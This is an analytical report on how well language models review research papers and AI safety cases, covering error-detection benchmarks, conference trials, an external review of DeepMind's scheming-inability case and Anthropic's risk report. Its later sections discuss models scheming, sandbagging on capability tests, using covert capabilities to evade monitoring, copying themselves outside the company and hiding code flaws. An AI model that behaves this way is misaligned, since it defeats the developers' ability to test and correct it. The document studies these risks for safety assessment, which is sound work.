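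Automated reviewers still miss many errors, as do human reviewers. *PRISM* (2026) reports that one automated reviewer found 64.4% of the critical flaws in a set of papers, compared with 31.1% for human reviews.

Different models also miss different errors. Together, the six models that Nguyen and colleagues tested found 83.3% of the errors, and Litvak's systems found 93 of the 100. But anyone who pools the models' findings also has to read all their false alarms. GPT-5.5 alone made 512 comments on Litvak's ten papers, and nobody checked how many were correct.

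### How many flags are real

Even a model with high recall can produce a list of mostly false alarms. Suppose a safety case has 100 premises, two of which are fatally flawed, and a model flags 80% of flawed premises and 10% of sound ones. On average, it would flag about ten sound premises and fewer than two flawed ones.

| Premises | Number | Expected flags |
|---|---|---|
| Fatally flawed | 2 | 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 |
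| Sound | 98 | 98 × 0.1 = 9.8 |
| Total | 100 | 11.4 |

On average, 1.6 of about 11 flags are real (14%), so an engineer would have to investigate about seven flags for each fatal flaw found. Investigating all the flags is still far less work than investigating all 100 premises. The greater danger is a flaw that the model doesn't flag. If it detects each of the two flaws independently, there is a 36% chance (1 − 0.8²) that it misses at least one.

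A second model could help an engineer either find more fatal flaws or check fewer false flags. Suppose it is as good as the first and its mistakes are independent. An engineer who investigates everything that either model flags will find 96% of the fatal flaws, but will have about 21 flags to check, of which 9% are real. An engineer who investigates only what both models flag will have about two flags to check, of which 57% are real, but recall falls to 64%. Real models share some of their mistakes, so the benefit would be smaller. Running one model repeatedly also adds flags to check. Jayaram and colleagues give the example of a model that raises ten issues per pass and has a 10% chance each time of finding the critical error. After ten passes, someone has to read about 100 issues to find one real error.

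The false-alarm rate in this example is the share of sound premises that are flagged, whereas Zubeldia and colleagues report the share of flags that are clearly false. That second share was below 10% for most of their systems, but it is 86% in the example. It depends heavily on what counts as a real flaw. A correct remark about a typo is not a false positive in their benchmark, but an engineer looking for a fatal flaw would still have to read and dismiss it. Similarly, 83% of the flags that Bianchi and colleagues examined were real mistakes, but only 27% were substantive.

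Some kinds of flag are also much less reliable than others. Across the leading systems that Zubeldia and colleagues tested, the share of objections to mathematics that were false was 30% in the clean astrophysics papers and 67% in the machine-learning papers. Asking a model to find problems can also produce false alarms. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), six models reviewed statistical claims for "any statistical issues", and all six criticised every valid claim.

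### Which errors models miss

Results are mixed on whether models find numerical errors more reliably than faulty reasoning. Skepthical, which runs code to check calculations, found 80% of the numerical errors in astrophysics papers and 91% of those in machine-learning papers. OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 found only 47.3% of small changes to formulas and numbers, but did better on faulty reasoning (70.0%), false claims (83.3%) and errors in experimental design or analysis (85.2%). The reasoning score may be based on very few errors, since every system compared scored a multiple of 10% in that category.

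Other tests of reasoning gave much lower scores. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (Dycke and Gurevych, 2025) planted errors that broke the logic connecting a paper's findings, results and conclusions. On 115 of these papers, the best system in *ProReviewer* (2026), which used a small model, mentioned the error 27% of the time. A system with a far larger model mentioned it only 21% of the time. These systems were writing general reviews, which probably lowered their scores. ProReviewer sometimes noted the error in its working log but left it out of the review.

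FLAWS has the most evidence about unsupported assumptions, because just over half of its errors are of that type. Xi and colleagues rank the models within each type but do not directly compare one type with another. Their filtering step allows a rough comparison, since it shows how many errors each model found before the researchers discarded them:

| Type of error | GPT-5 found | Gemini 2.5 Pro found |
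|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | 63% | 44% |
| Algorithms and proofs | 53% | 61% |
| Incorrect or incomplete analysis | 34% | 33% |

GPT-5 did better on assumptions than on proofs, and Gemini did the opposite, so the results don't suggest that assumptions are harder in general. But each model was looking for errors it had planted itself, and was told that the paper contained one. The instructions for planting errors also required each one to be detectable from the text, which rules out many unstated premises.

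There is hardly any evidence about missing controls, the comparisons an experiment needs to rule out other explanations. Only two of SPOT's 91 errors concern experimental set-up. Zubeldia and colleagues left missing controls out because they are hard to score, and Bianchi and colleagues told their checker not to comment on experimental design.

Litvak's benchmark comes closest to testing whether models can find unstated premises, because some of its errors are deletions. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of them deletions. Litvak removed the details of preregistration (a public plan made before a study) from one paper, along with a statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. The paper's conclusion still depended on full reporting, but that premise was now unstated. Without the deleted text, a reader can't rule out that the researchers reported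 only the results they liked, and no system raised this.

### From planted errors to weak assumptions

A planted error is usually a local change to a sound text, and it often conflicts with the rest of the text. But an argument may rely on a weak assumption throughout, such as the independence of the drone's two low-battery warnings, so that nothing in the text looks wrong.

Some benchmarks spread each error across several passages. The models that planted errors for FLAWS could change multiple passages to keep a paper consistent, and *Not Search, But Scan* (2026) requires each error to involve at least three small edits on different pages or in different paragraphs. Such errors are harder to find, but each was still added to an argument that worked without it. McAleese and colleagues did not test CriticGPT on bugs spread across many lines of a program.

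Real mistakes may also be harder to find than planted ones. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) found that models did substantially worse on errors from published corrections, some of which required background knowledge, than on artificial errors. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) reports that its review system had a smaller advantage on withdrawn papers, and likewise suggests that planted errors are easier. Scoring real errors is difficult too. When a review criticised Lemma 9 of a paper that had been withdrawn for an unspecified "flaw in Lemma 9", the automated grader did not score it as an exact match. But the planted errors used to train CriticGPT were harder for people to spot than natural bugs, because contractors had deliberately made them subtle.

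*Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?* (2026) describes an encouraging case in which several language models independently noticed a flaw that affected a whole study, using only the study's paper. The study tested a model that recognises people's gestures from rescue drones. Information from the test data had reached that model during training, a fault known as data leakage, so its high accuracy was not good evidence that it would work on new people. This is only one paper, and data leakage is a well-known fault that a language model could recognise from similar cases, while a wiring fault peculiar to one drone would be harder to recognise.

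Models may do better on such faults if they have to check premises against outside evidence. Skepthical must retrieve and read the cited papers, and it found 46.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics papers, while no other system found more than 26.7%. Claude Code could have downloaded the same papers but never did. Skepthical's advantage disappeared on machine-learning papers, probably because the models' training data already covered that literature. Training data is unlikely to cover the wiring of a new drone, so a developer who supplies the design documents should also make the model check each premise against them.

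## Trials of language models in peer review

Researchers who review a paper for a journal or conference, like reviewers of a safety case, have to find what the conclusion depends on and judge whether those things are true. Peer review is much easier to study than safety case review, because a large conference can receive more than 20,000 papers a year, most of which get several independent reviews, and some conferences publish the reviews.

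The results do not transfer directly to safety cases. Reviewers of a paper also judge whether the work is new and suits the venue, which hardly matters when assessing the safety of a drone's battery. Mistakes in peer review usually do less harm, since other researchers can correct or ignore a bad paper. A crash can also prove a safety case wrong, but no later event settles whether a conference should have accepted a paper. Most trials therefore compare models with human reviewers, who often disagree with one another.

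### Overlap with human reviewers

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?*, had GPT-4 comment on 4,805 papers from Nature-family journals and the machine-learning conference ICLR. They then used software to measure how many of its comments made the same point as an individual human reviewer:

| Comparison | Nature-family journals | ICLR |
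|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a human reviewer | 30.9% | 39.2% |
| Two human reviewers | 28.6% | 35.3% |
| GPT-4's comments on a different paper and a human reviewer | 0.4% | 3.9% |

The last row is a chance baseline, which the trials on safety cases lacked. It shows that the matches were specific to each paper. The unmatched comments, which made up more than half of GPT-4's output in each comparison with a single reviewer, may still have been generic.

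Overlap between GPT-4's comments and a human reviewer's does not measure correctness, since both can make the same mistake. Two human reviewers agree on only about a third of their comments, so matching that level is a modest result.

GPT-4 was more likely to raise a point if several reviewers had also raised it. On the Nature-family papers, it raised 11% of the comments made by one reviewer and 32% of those made by three or more. Liang and his co-authors take this as a sign that GPT-4 identifies the major issues, but several reviewers may also mention a problem because it is easy to see. An unstated premise that only one expert noticed would be among the single-reviewer comments, which GPT-4 raised least often.

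GPT-4 also focused on different aspects of a paper than human reviewers did. At ICLR it commented on the implications of the research seven times as often as they did, and on novelty about a tenth as often. It asked for tests on more datasets twice as often, but they asked for ablations, experiments that remove one component to see whether it matters, nearly seven times as often. An ablation tests a paper's explanation of its results, so this difference suggests that GPT-4 focused more on the amount of evidence than on the reasoning.

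Newer models and human reviewers tend to criticise different things. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) found that models often complained about weak comparisons with existing methods, while people more often complained about missing analysis of computing costs. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026), every model tested criticised the writing less often than people did. Llama-3.3-70B also questioned the validity of the conclusions less often, by about nine percentage points. That last difference matters to a developer choosing a model to review safety cases, but a total overlap score would not show it.

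### Live trials at conferences

Conferences have since tested language models on real submissions. ICLR 2025 used one to try to improve the human reviews. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, randomly divided the papers into three groups, in which none, half or all of the reviews were selected for feedback. A system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet read each selected review and pointed out vague comments, questions the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. Reviewers could ignore the feedback.

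Reviewers changed 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback from a language model, compared with 9.4% in the control group. Two researchers who did not know which version was the revised one preferred it in 89 of 100 pairs, though all 100 came from reviewers who had followed most of the advice. The feedback had no significant effect on average score changes. The conference accepted 32.3% of the papers with feedback and 30.8% of those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

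The trial by Thakkar and colleagues shows that a model can help a person explain a weak assumption. One reviewer had complained that three theorems required a condition called interpolation, "considered a strong assumption to have". After the system prompted the reviewer to explain why the assumption would cause problems in this case, the reviewer cited earlier work that had gone beyond it and asked how the paper's algorithm would behave without it. The trial does not test whether a model can find a weak assumption, because Thakkar and colleagues did not let the system suggest new objections.

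The AAAI-26 conference had a model write whole reviews. Each of the 22,977 papers in full review received one labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) that the AI reviews took less than a day to produce and cost under a dollar per paper. The system examined each paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in separate stages, then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. It gave no score or recommendation.

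In 5,834 survey responses, authors and committee members rated AI reviews better than human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest lead, 0.67 points on a five-point scale, was for identifying technical errors. AI reviews were rated worse for overemphasising minor issues (by 0.38 points) and for making technical errors (by 0.22). These ratings are the opinions of volunteers, and authors favoured the AI reviews more than committee members did.

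Among committee members, 47% agreed that the AI review had found concerns a person would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had overlooked points a person would probably have caught. Only 14% said it had changed their evaluation of the paper. A regulator would need to know how serious the overlooked points were, which these figures do not measure.

The most common complaint in the written comments was that the AI reviews misjudged novelty, significance and impact. Some of these misjudgments may come from how the system combined its findings. In a test with planted errors, the stage that assessed significance found 53% of the significance errors, but the final review mentioned only 45%.

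ICML 2026 tested rules for human reviewers. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, started with 16,877 papers whose authors allowed reviewers some use of language models, and randomly moved 1,686 of them to a complete ban. The ban made almost no difference to the results:

| | Ban | Limited use |
|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
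| Average review length (characters) | 3,383 | 3,633 |

The rules for limited use let reviewers ask a model to explain the paper or polish their writing, but not to look for weaknesses. In a survey afterwards, 22.5% of those under the ban said they had used a model, and 36.5% of those allowed limited use admitted to something the rules forbade. The trial therefore measures the effect of a policy, and does not settle whether a model's criticisms help or harm a review. NeurIPS designed a more direct experiment for 2026. It randomly assigns reviewers to work alone, to chat freely with a model about the paper, or to chat with structured guidance, and the people who rate the reviews do not know which group each reviewer was in.

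Authors can also use a model before anyone else reviews their work, as a developer might before sending a safety case to a regulator. Google's Paper Assistant Tool gave private feedback on about 4,500 papers before the ICML 2026 deadline. *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program*, by Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, describes a survey in which 35.4% of authors with theoretical papers said the tool had found a significant gap that took more than an hour to fix. Among authors with experimental results, 31% ran new experiments in response to the feedback. These responses are good evidence that the tool found real problems, because the authors had to do the extra work themselves. But only 869 people responded, and satisfied authors may have been more likely to do so. The survey also did not measure how many gaps the tool missed.

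### Experts mark each criticism

A more informative test is to ask experts whether each criticism is right. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, recruited 45 scientists to assess 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from Nature-family journals. Over 469 hours, the scientists judged whether each criticism was correct and significant, and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. They also chose the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

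| Reviewer | Correct | Significance of correct criticisms (0 to 2) | Correct, significant and well evidenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 50.2% |
| Worst human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 36.2% |

The models were wrong more often than the best human, but their correct criticisms were more significant. All three models beat the best human on the combined measure, but only GPT-5.2's lead was statistically significant. The models could make at most five criticisms per paper, while the human reviews averaged about nine, so the models may have benefited from leaving out trivial points. When two scientists rated the same criticism, they agreed on its significance only 60% of the time (kappa 0.31).

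About a quarter of the models' criticisms matched nothing in the human reviews. The scientists judged 82% of these correct, nearly the same share as for the other criticisms. A score based on overlap with the human reviews would have counted all the unmatched criticisms as failures.

Many of the models' faults came from missing information about what is normal in a field. GPT-5.2 criticized a particle physics paper for not documenting its analysis well enough for outsiders to reproduce it. This was true, but the expert explained that CERN keeps such details internally and does not expect authors to publish them. Safety engineers have similar conventions, and a model that lacks this information may report a standard practice as a serious gap.

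Another common fault was reporting something as missing when it was in the paper. Claude Opus 4.5 criticised a study of future air quality for not correcting a known bias in climate models, although the paper included an equation for that correction. Kim, Yoon and colleagues attribute such mistakes to models losing information as they summarise several long files. In a long safety case, a model could likewise report a premise as unsupported because it had lost the supporting information.

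The models were better than most people at laborious checks. One expert was impressed that GPT-5.2 had compared a paper's equations with its code, which the expert rarely had time to do.

A newer model did better still in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* by King and Worthington (2026). They had Claude Opus 4.8 review 124 draft papers from a Harvard service that pays experts to review colleagues' work. GPT-5.5 then compared the AI and human reviews, and former journal editors compared a sample. The AI reviews scored better on every measure and made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* that both the editors and GPT-5.5 preferred the AI reviews in the large majority of cases.

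The human reviewers had instructions to be comprehensive and to help the author improve the paper, not to judge whether it was fit to publish. The result is therefore strong evidence about how well models list objections, but weaker evidence about how well they find the most important one. Turner (*AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, 2026) calls the result a limited demonstration and argues that deciding what to publish still needs an accountable editor.

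Smaller journal studies have had conflicting results. King and Worthington cite a comparison of reviews of 119 BMJ Open articles, in which human reviewers made more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. They also cite *AI as a peer reviewer* by Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues (2026), which covers 40 manuscripts from a cardiology journal. Two editors who did not know which reviews came from a model rated the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria. In a study presented at the Peer Review Congress, human reviews improved with AI were ranked above those by people or AI alone, though knowing that AI was involved affected the ratings.

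### Telling fatal flaws from minor ones

The best evidence on whether models can prioritise comes from Jin's (2026) *What Makes a Good AI Review?*, which covers 48 papers about AI safety and alignment, half of them accepted. Jin used the decisions of area chairs, the senior researchers who weigh the reviews and the authors' replies, to identify 79 "decisive blockers", concerns that counted decisively against a rejected paper. Accepted papers had none by definition.

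Jin tested four review systems, some of them with more than one model. One ran Claude Opus with the single prompt from Liang and colleagues' study. It found 68% of the decisive blockers and 48% of the concerns that authors had resolved, so it was better at finding the serious problems. But it treated 49% of its own concerns as decisive on accepted papers and 52% on rejected ones. It raised between ten and eleven concerns per paper, so an author would receive about five objections labeled decisive whether the paper was accepted or rejected. On rejected papers, only a third of those objections matched a real blocker.

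Looking only at the system's three most severe concerns about each accepted paper did not help, because it rated at least 90% of them as decisive. In one case, a human reviewer noted that a paper's main measure lacked formal validation, a moderate concern that the authors resolved. The system described the same problem as fatal. A more cautious system, which used several copies of GPT-4o, rated only 10% of its concerns on accepted papers as decisive, but it found only about 30% of the blockers.

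These figures partly measure tone, because most of the systems did not label their concerns by severity and Jin had a model infer severity from the wording. The systems also read the final versions of accepted papers, in which authors had already fixed many problems. An area chair may also accept a paper despite a fatal flaw that nobody noticed. Still, a reviewer that raises as many fatal objections to good papers as to bad ones does little to help tell them apart. Developers could run the same check by testing whether a model reports fewer fatal flaws in safety cases that experts consider sound.

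Jin's results are compatible with the high significance scores that Kim, Yoon and colleagues found, because the scientists in that study called a criticism significant if addressing it would meaningfully improve the paper. That is a much lower bar than deciding whether the paper is accepted. *PRISM* reports a more favourable result on ordering, since both human and automated reviewers put critical flaws first almost all the time. However, they all scored about 0.97, so the measure hardly distinguishes good reviewers from bad ones.

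### Scores and human disagreement

Other models, such as GPT-4o, are too generous. Li (2025), in *Unveiling the Merits and Defects of LLMs in Automatic Review Generation*, found that when describing weaknesses, GPT-4o mentioned 59% fewer distinct things than people did. Its reviews of weak papers had only 5.7% more content than its reviews of good ones, compared with 50% more for human reviews. Claude Opus was too harsh, but like GPT-4o, it did not adjust its criticism much to the quality of the paper.

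Changing the model can also reverse the verdict. With the prompt from Liang and colleagues, Jin's software classified Claude Opus's reviews as recommending rejection for 97% of the accepted papers, compared with 36% for GPT-4o's reviews. The figures depend on how one infers a verdict from the text, but the gap was large under every method Jin tried.

Generous reviews may have affected real decisions. *The AI Review Lottery* (2024) compared similar papers at ICLR 2024 and estimated that an AI-assisted review raised a paper's chance of acceptance by 3.1 percentage points, or 4.9 points for borderline papers. The reviews were not assigned at random, so hidden differences between the papers could explain part of the effect. Some authors have also tried to influence automated reviewers through the text of their submissions. *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* (Ananya,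 2026) describes how vulnerable such tools are.

Defenders of AI reviews can reply that human reviews are noisy too. In 2021 the NeurIPS conference sent 10% of its submissions to two independent committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees disagreed about 23% of these papers, and that about half of the accepted papers would change if the conference repeated the process. The disagreement rate in a similar 2014 experiment was 25.9%, according to *The Review Lottery* (2026).

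The 2021 figures imply that each committee accepted about 23% of the papers and that their kappa was only about 0.35. Agreement with human decisions is a poor test of a reviewer, because a program that rejected every paper would agree with one committee on about 77% of papers, as often as the second committee did.

Human reviewers also miss serious flaws. Kim, Deng and colleagues mention an experiment in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw researchers had inserted into a paper.

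Some human disagreement is useful, however, because different people notice different things. When Kim, Yoon and colleagues compared criticisms from two human reviewers of the same paper, only about 3% of the pairs made the same point, compared with 21% for two AI reviewers. Part of that gap probably comes from the AI reviewers' shorter lists. Together, the three models commented on 83% of the parts of a paper that a human reviewer had criticised, but made only 46% of the human reviewer's criticisms. A developer who replaced three human reviewers of a safety case with three models could therefore lose many of the objections the humans would have raised, even if the models examined most of the same claims.

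## Reviews of published AI safety cases by experts and by a model

AI companies publish safety arguments about their own models, and outsiders have reviewed some of these arguments in detail. These reviews are closer to the real task than tests with planted errors, because the documents are actual safety arguments. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a team of safety specialists later spent three months reviewing it. In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report that includes a review by one of its own models, Claude Mythos 5. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the same part of the report in October.

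### Google DeepMind's argument

Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. They did not try to show that the model's goals were good, which is harder. They argued that it lacked the necessary abilities:

1. To cause severe harm, a scheming model needs both stealth and situational awareness.
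2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of them.
3. Therefore it cannot cause severe harm by scheming.

Stealth is the ability to get around oversight unnoticed, and according to the argument, a model would need as much of it as the most skilled people have. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, such as whether it is being tested. DeepMind supported the first step of the argument with published research and its own threat analysis, and the second with tests on small proxy tasks.

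This argument has the same structure as the drone argument with two low-battery warnings. Two claims support the second step, so it still holds if the claim about stealth is wrong, as long as the model does lack situational awareness. The conclusion is most sensitive to the first step because that step has no backup.

### The external review

In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) describe how they examined this argument. Stephen Barrett also led the trial with the panel of simulated experts, and his co-author Robin Bloomfield helped create Assurance 2.0, the method the team used. Six people each worked about one day a week for three months, roughly four person-months in total. Some of them had not worked on safety cases before. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and had a chance to comment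 on a draft, but otherwise they worked from published documents.

The review went roughly as follows:

1. Each member read the safety case alone and wrote down concerns.
2. The team checked what the case covered and whether its logic was valid.
3. They drew up a model of the system and brainstormed ways in which it could cause severe harm.
4. They weighed the evidence and looked for counterexamples.
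5. They wrote three "counter-cases", which are structured arguments that the safety case does not justify using the model.

To counter the confirmation bias of people who write safety cases, the reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe, an approach they took from Nancy Leveson. They also recommend that reviewers form their own views before discussing them, because a group can easily settle on the first idea someone mentions.

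Many of their concerns were about terms the safety case left undefined. It did not define severe harm, so the reviewers defined it themselves as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They could not tell whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Gmail.

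These gaps leave premises unstated, so a reader cannot tell, for example, where the case assumes the model will be used. The argument depends on that assumption because a model that only answers researchers' questions has far fewer ways to cause harm than one that can change Android's code. Barrett and colleagues say that with closer contact with DeepMind, they could have rejected the case early because of such gaps and asked for the missing information.

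### People under ordinary oversight

The first step of the argument assumes that employees under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. If only the most skilled people can get past normal checks, then an AI model under similar checks would need to be as stealthy as they are. DeepMind described the support for this assumption as "threat modelling and examples". Barrett and colleagues found no formal threat modelling and no worked examples, only a short paragraph arguing that oversight of employees had been good enough in the past.

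They then looked for counterexamples and give two:

- On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. One estimate puts the losses in the UK alone at $2 billion or more.
- On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. The firm lost more than $460 million.

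Neither incident required any stealth. Someone with access to an important system made one bad change, and the ordinary checks failed to stop it.

The examples show that the premise is false as written, at least if CrowdStrike's losses count as severe harm. They are weaker evidence against a narrower premise that DeepMind could use instead, that people cannot cause such harm *on purpose* without great stealth, because both incidents were accidents. A saboteur would have to know which bad change the checks would miss, and might get caught while finding out. Knight Capital's loss was also less than half of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. In another paper, DeepMind defined severe harm as incidents that significantly harm humanity, and even the CrowdStrike incident might not meet that definition.

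However, the narrower premise would still need evidence, and a model differs from an employee in important ways. According to the second counter-case, AI systems work faster and at greater scale, many copies can make the same mistake at once, and they can produce more than people can realistically check. The people checking also get tired, rush, or trust the machine too much.

If the objection succeeds, a model could cause severe harm without exceptional stealth, so poor results on the stealth tests would no longer show that it was safe. The safety case would then depend entirely on situational awareness, and the support for that part is also weak. DeepMind says experts agree that a model needs at least basic situational awareness to cause severe harm, and cites two works. The reviewers conclude that these works show only that situational awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety.

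### Could the model have hidden its abilities?

The reviewers assessed the tests by comparing how likely the results would be if the claim were true with how likely they would be if it were false. Good's measure of how strongly evidence supports a claim is based on the same comparison. The reviewers answered in words rather than numbers because the probabilities would be very subjective and the tests overlapped.

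| Claim | Support from the stealth tests | Support from the situational awareness tests |
|---|---|---|
| The model does not reliably do well on tasks like these | Moderate | Moderate |
| The model lacks the ability that would matter in real use | Weak | Weak |

The safety case depends on the claims in the second row. The two reviewers who did this work found it a useful discipline but did not find the ratings directly useful.

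One reason for the weak support is possible sandbagging, when a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. Barrett and colleagues object that DeepMind offers no proof that Gemini was not sandbagging. Sandbagging is more serious than a flaw in a single test because it could defeat both legs together, as the shared voltage sensor did in the drone example.

Gemini might have sandbagged on the tests used as evidence that it lacks situational awareness. This weakens a possible reply from DeepMind, that a model without situational awareness would not know when to sandbag. More tests of the same type would not solve this problem. The reviewers argue more generally that in a high-risk setting, observing the behaviour of a system whose inner workings nobody understands cannot provide enough assurance by itself. In their third counter-case, they add that aviation, nuclear power and other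 industries also require evidence about how an organisation develops and manages a product.

Even if the test results were right in 2025, they will become outdated, because developers want models to have more situational awareness, which makes them more useful. The reviewers therefore wanted the safety case to specify what behaviour would show that it no longer held.

### Picking the weakest part first

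Barrett and colleagues recommend that reviewers ask a developer how confident it is in its main claim, or at least which parts of the case it considers weakest. Ideally, the reviewers should choose the weakest parts themselves before they see the developer's answer. Otherwise they may accept the developer's choice and so miss, too, the premises that the developer never thought to doubt.

The team did not follow this advice in their own review. They thought confidence was worth estimating only once a safety case was logically sound and its authors had dealt with the known doubts, and this one had not reached that stage. So even after four person-months of expert work, they had not identified one premise as the weakest. They came closest to a ranking when they chose the three counter-cases from a longer list, picking those that seemed most promising and that targeted the parts the argument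 most depends on.

The advice also applies to tests of language models. Many safety documents contain a section on limitations, and a model that reads it can repeat the developer's own concerns. A tester who wants to know which weaknesses the model can find on its own should remove that section first.

### Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers models that existed on 15 July. One part assesses whether a misaligned model could use its access inside an organisation to cause a catastrophe, for example by falsifying the results of safety research. A model is misaligned if its behaviour or hidden aims conflict with what its developers intended. The assessment mainly concerns Mythos 5 and Model 2, a slightly more capable model that Anthropic uses only internally. Anthropic rated the risk "low", up from "very low" in February.

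For each type of misalignment, Anthropic breaks the risk down as

*expected harm = probability × harm if it occurs × share of the harm not prevented*

It distinguishes known misalignment from two unknown types. Pervasive misalignment shows up across many situations, so training or testing should reveal it. Context-dependent misalignment appears only in particular situations, which the tests may not include.

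| Type | Probability | Harm if it occurs | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since Anthropic has seen it | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No estimate | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Low when combined with the harm (Claim 4) | Included in Claim 4 | Low (Claim 5) |

Claim 7 is that Anthropic has thought of the important ways a model could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic lists eight, including a model hiding flaws in code to help a later model and a model copying itself to computers outside the company. Claim 8 is that there is little risk of someone deliberately making a model misaligned.

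### If models can hide what they do

Claim 1, that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, does not appear in the formula. Anthropic uses the term for a model's ability to deliberately undermine the oversight that should evaluate and control it. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Anthropic concedes that many of its other claims would fail if this one did. The arguments for the claims suggest which would suffer most:

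| Claim | Main support | If Claim 1 is false |
|---|---|---|
| 2. Known misalignment does little harm | The bad behaviour seen so far is not catastrophic, and there is no sign of hidden aims | Weaker |
| 3. Unknown pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Earlier models, training and tests have shown no sign of it | Loses most of its support |
| 4. Unknown context-dependent misalignment does little harm | Similar evidence, plus the difficulty of carrying out a catastrophic attack | Loses much of its support |
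| 5. Safeguards are likely to prevent harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | A model would have to try several times, and monitoring would catch it | Loses most of its support |
| 6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent harm from unknown pervasive misalignment | They may still work if the alignment tests have failed | Loses most of its support |
| 7. The eight routes to catastrophe cover the risk | Staff tried to think of others | Mostly unaffected |
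| 8. Deliberate misalignment is a low risk | It is hard to do unnoticed, and few people would want to | Weaker |

Several of these arguments rely on not having seen any signs of trouble. To use invented numbers, suppose there is a 5% chance that a model is misaligned, and that Anthropic's checks would catch a misaligned model 90% of the time and never raise a false alarm. Finding nothing would then reduce the chance of misalignment to about 0.5%. If the model could hide so well that the checks would catch it only 10% of the time, the chance would fall only to about 4.5%. The same clean record can therefore be strong evidence or almost none, depending on Claim 1.

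Claim 1 also affects more than one part of the formula. A model that can hide from tests can probably also hide from monitoring, which would raise both the probability of unnoticed misalignment and the share of harm that Anthropic fails to prevent. The estimate in Claim 6 also has to apply to cases where Anthropic's tests have already failed. For this reason, thezvi rejects Claim 6, arguing that a developer is unlikely to have prevented the effects of pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. Anthropic calls prevention only "somewhat likely", but even that may be too optimistic.

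Claim 1 is a good candidate for the weakest assumption by two of the definitions given earlier, because a lot depends on it and checking it could change the conclusion. It may not be the least probable premise, though. The evidence for it is that models do badly when tested on concealing their actions and on reasoning without writing their thoughts down, and thezvi thinks it is probably true for now. But a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise those tests and do badly on purpose, the same problem the reviewers found in DeepMind's case.

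Anthropic appears to know this, since the first limitation it lists is that models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. In February, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had instead begun its argument with expectations based on earlier models and how Anthropic had trained them.

### Claude's review of the draft

Before publishing the August report, Anthropic had an instance of Mythos 5 review the misalignment section, and included the result as section 2.20. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes the review. Anthropic gave the model access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented or left out what the company knew, or redacted too much of it. The review took 24 minutes.

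Its review began with a conflict of interest: "I am a Claude model reviewing Anthropic's assessment of Claude models." It went on to describe the section as candid and largely faithful to the internal record, and then made three criticisms:

- One part was more reassuring than the full record supported.
- A mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some evaluations had leaked into the training data.
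- Anthropic had completely redacted an incident that was among the most informative about the models' alignment, although it could have published an abstract version.

Anthropic called the criticisms fair. It said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail with more time, but it published the report without doing so. According to the review, senior people at the company had disagreed about whether to raise the risk rating.

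The leaked evaluations matter to the argument because a model that has seen a test during training may have learned to give the right answers, which makes a good result weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. According to thezvi, Claude's review cites the part of the report that covers Claim 3.4, which treats good results in the alignment assessment as evidence against pervasive misalignment. Anthropic had asked about candour, but the review identified a problem with the evidence for one of the main claims.

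This is evidence that a model with access to the developer's records can find relevant information that a safety argument leaves out. Nobody asked the model for the weakest premise, so this doesn't show whether it can rank premises. None of the three criticisms, as The Next Web summarises them, is about covert capabilities. Anthropic had already admitted its doubts about Claim 1, so a reviewer checking the document for candour would have little reason to raise it.

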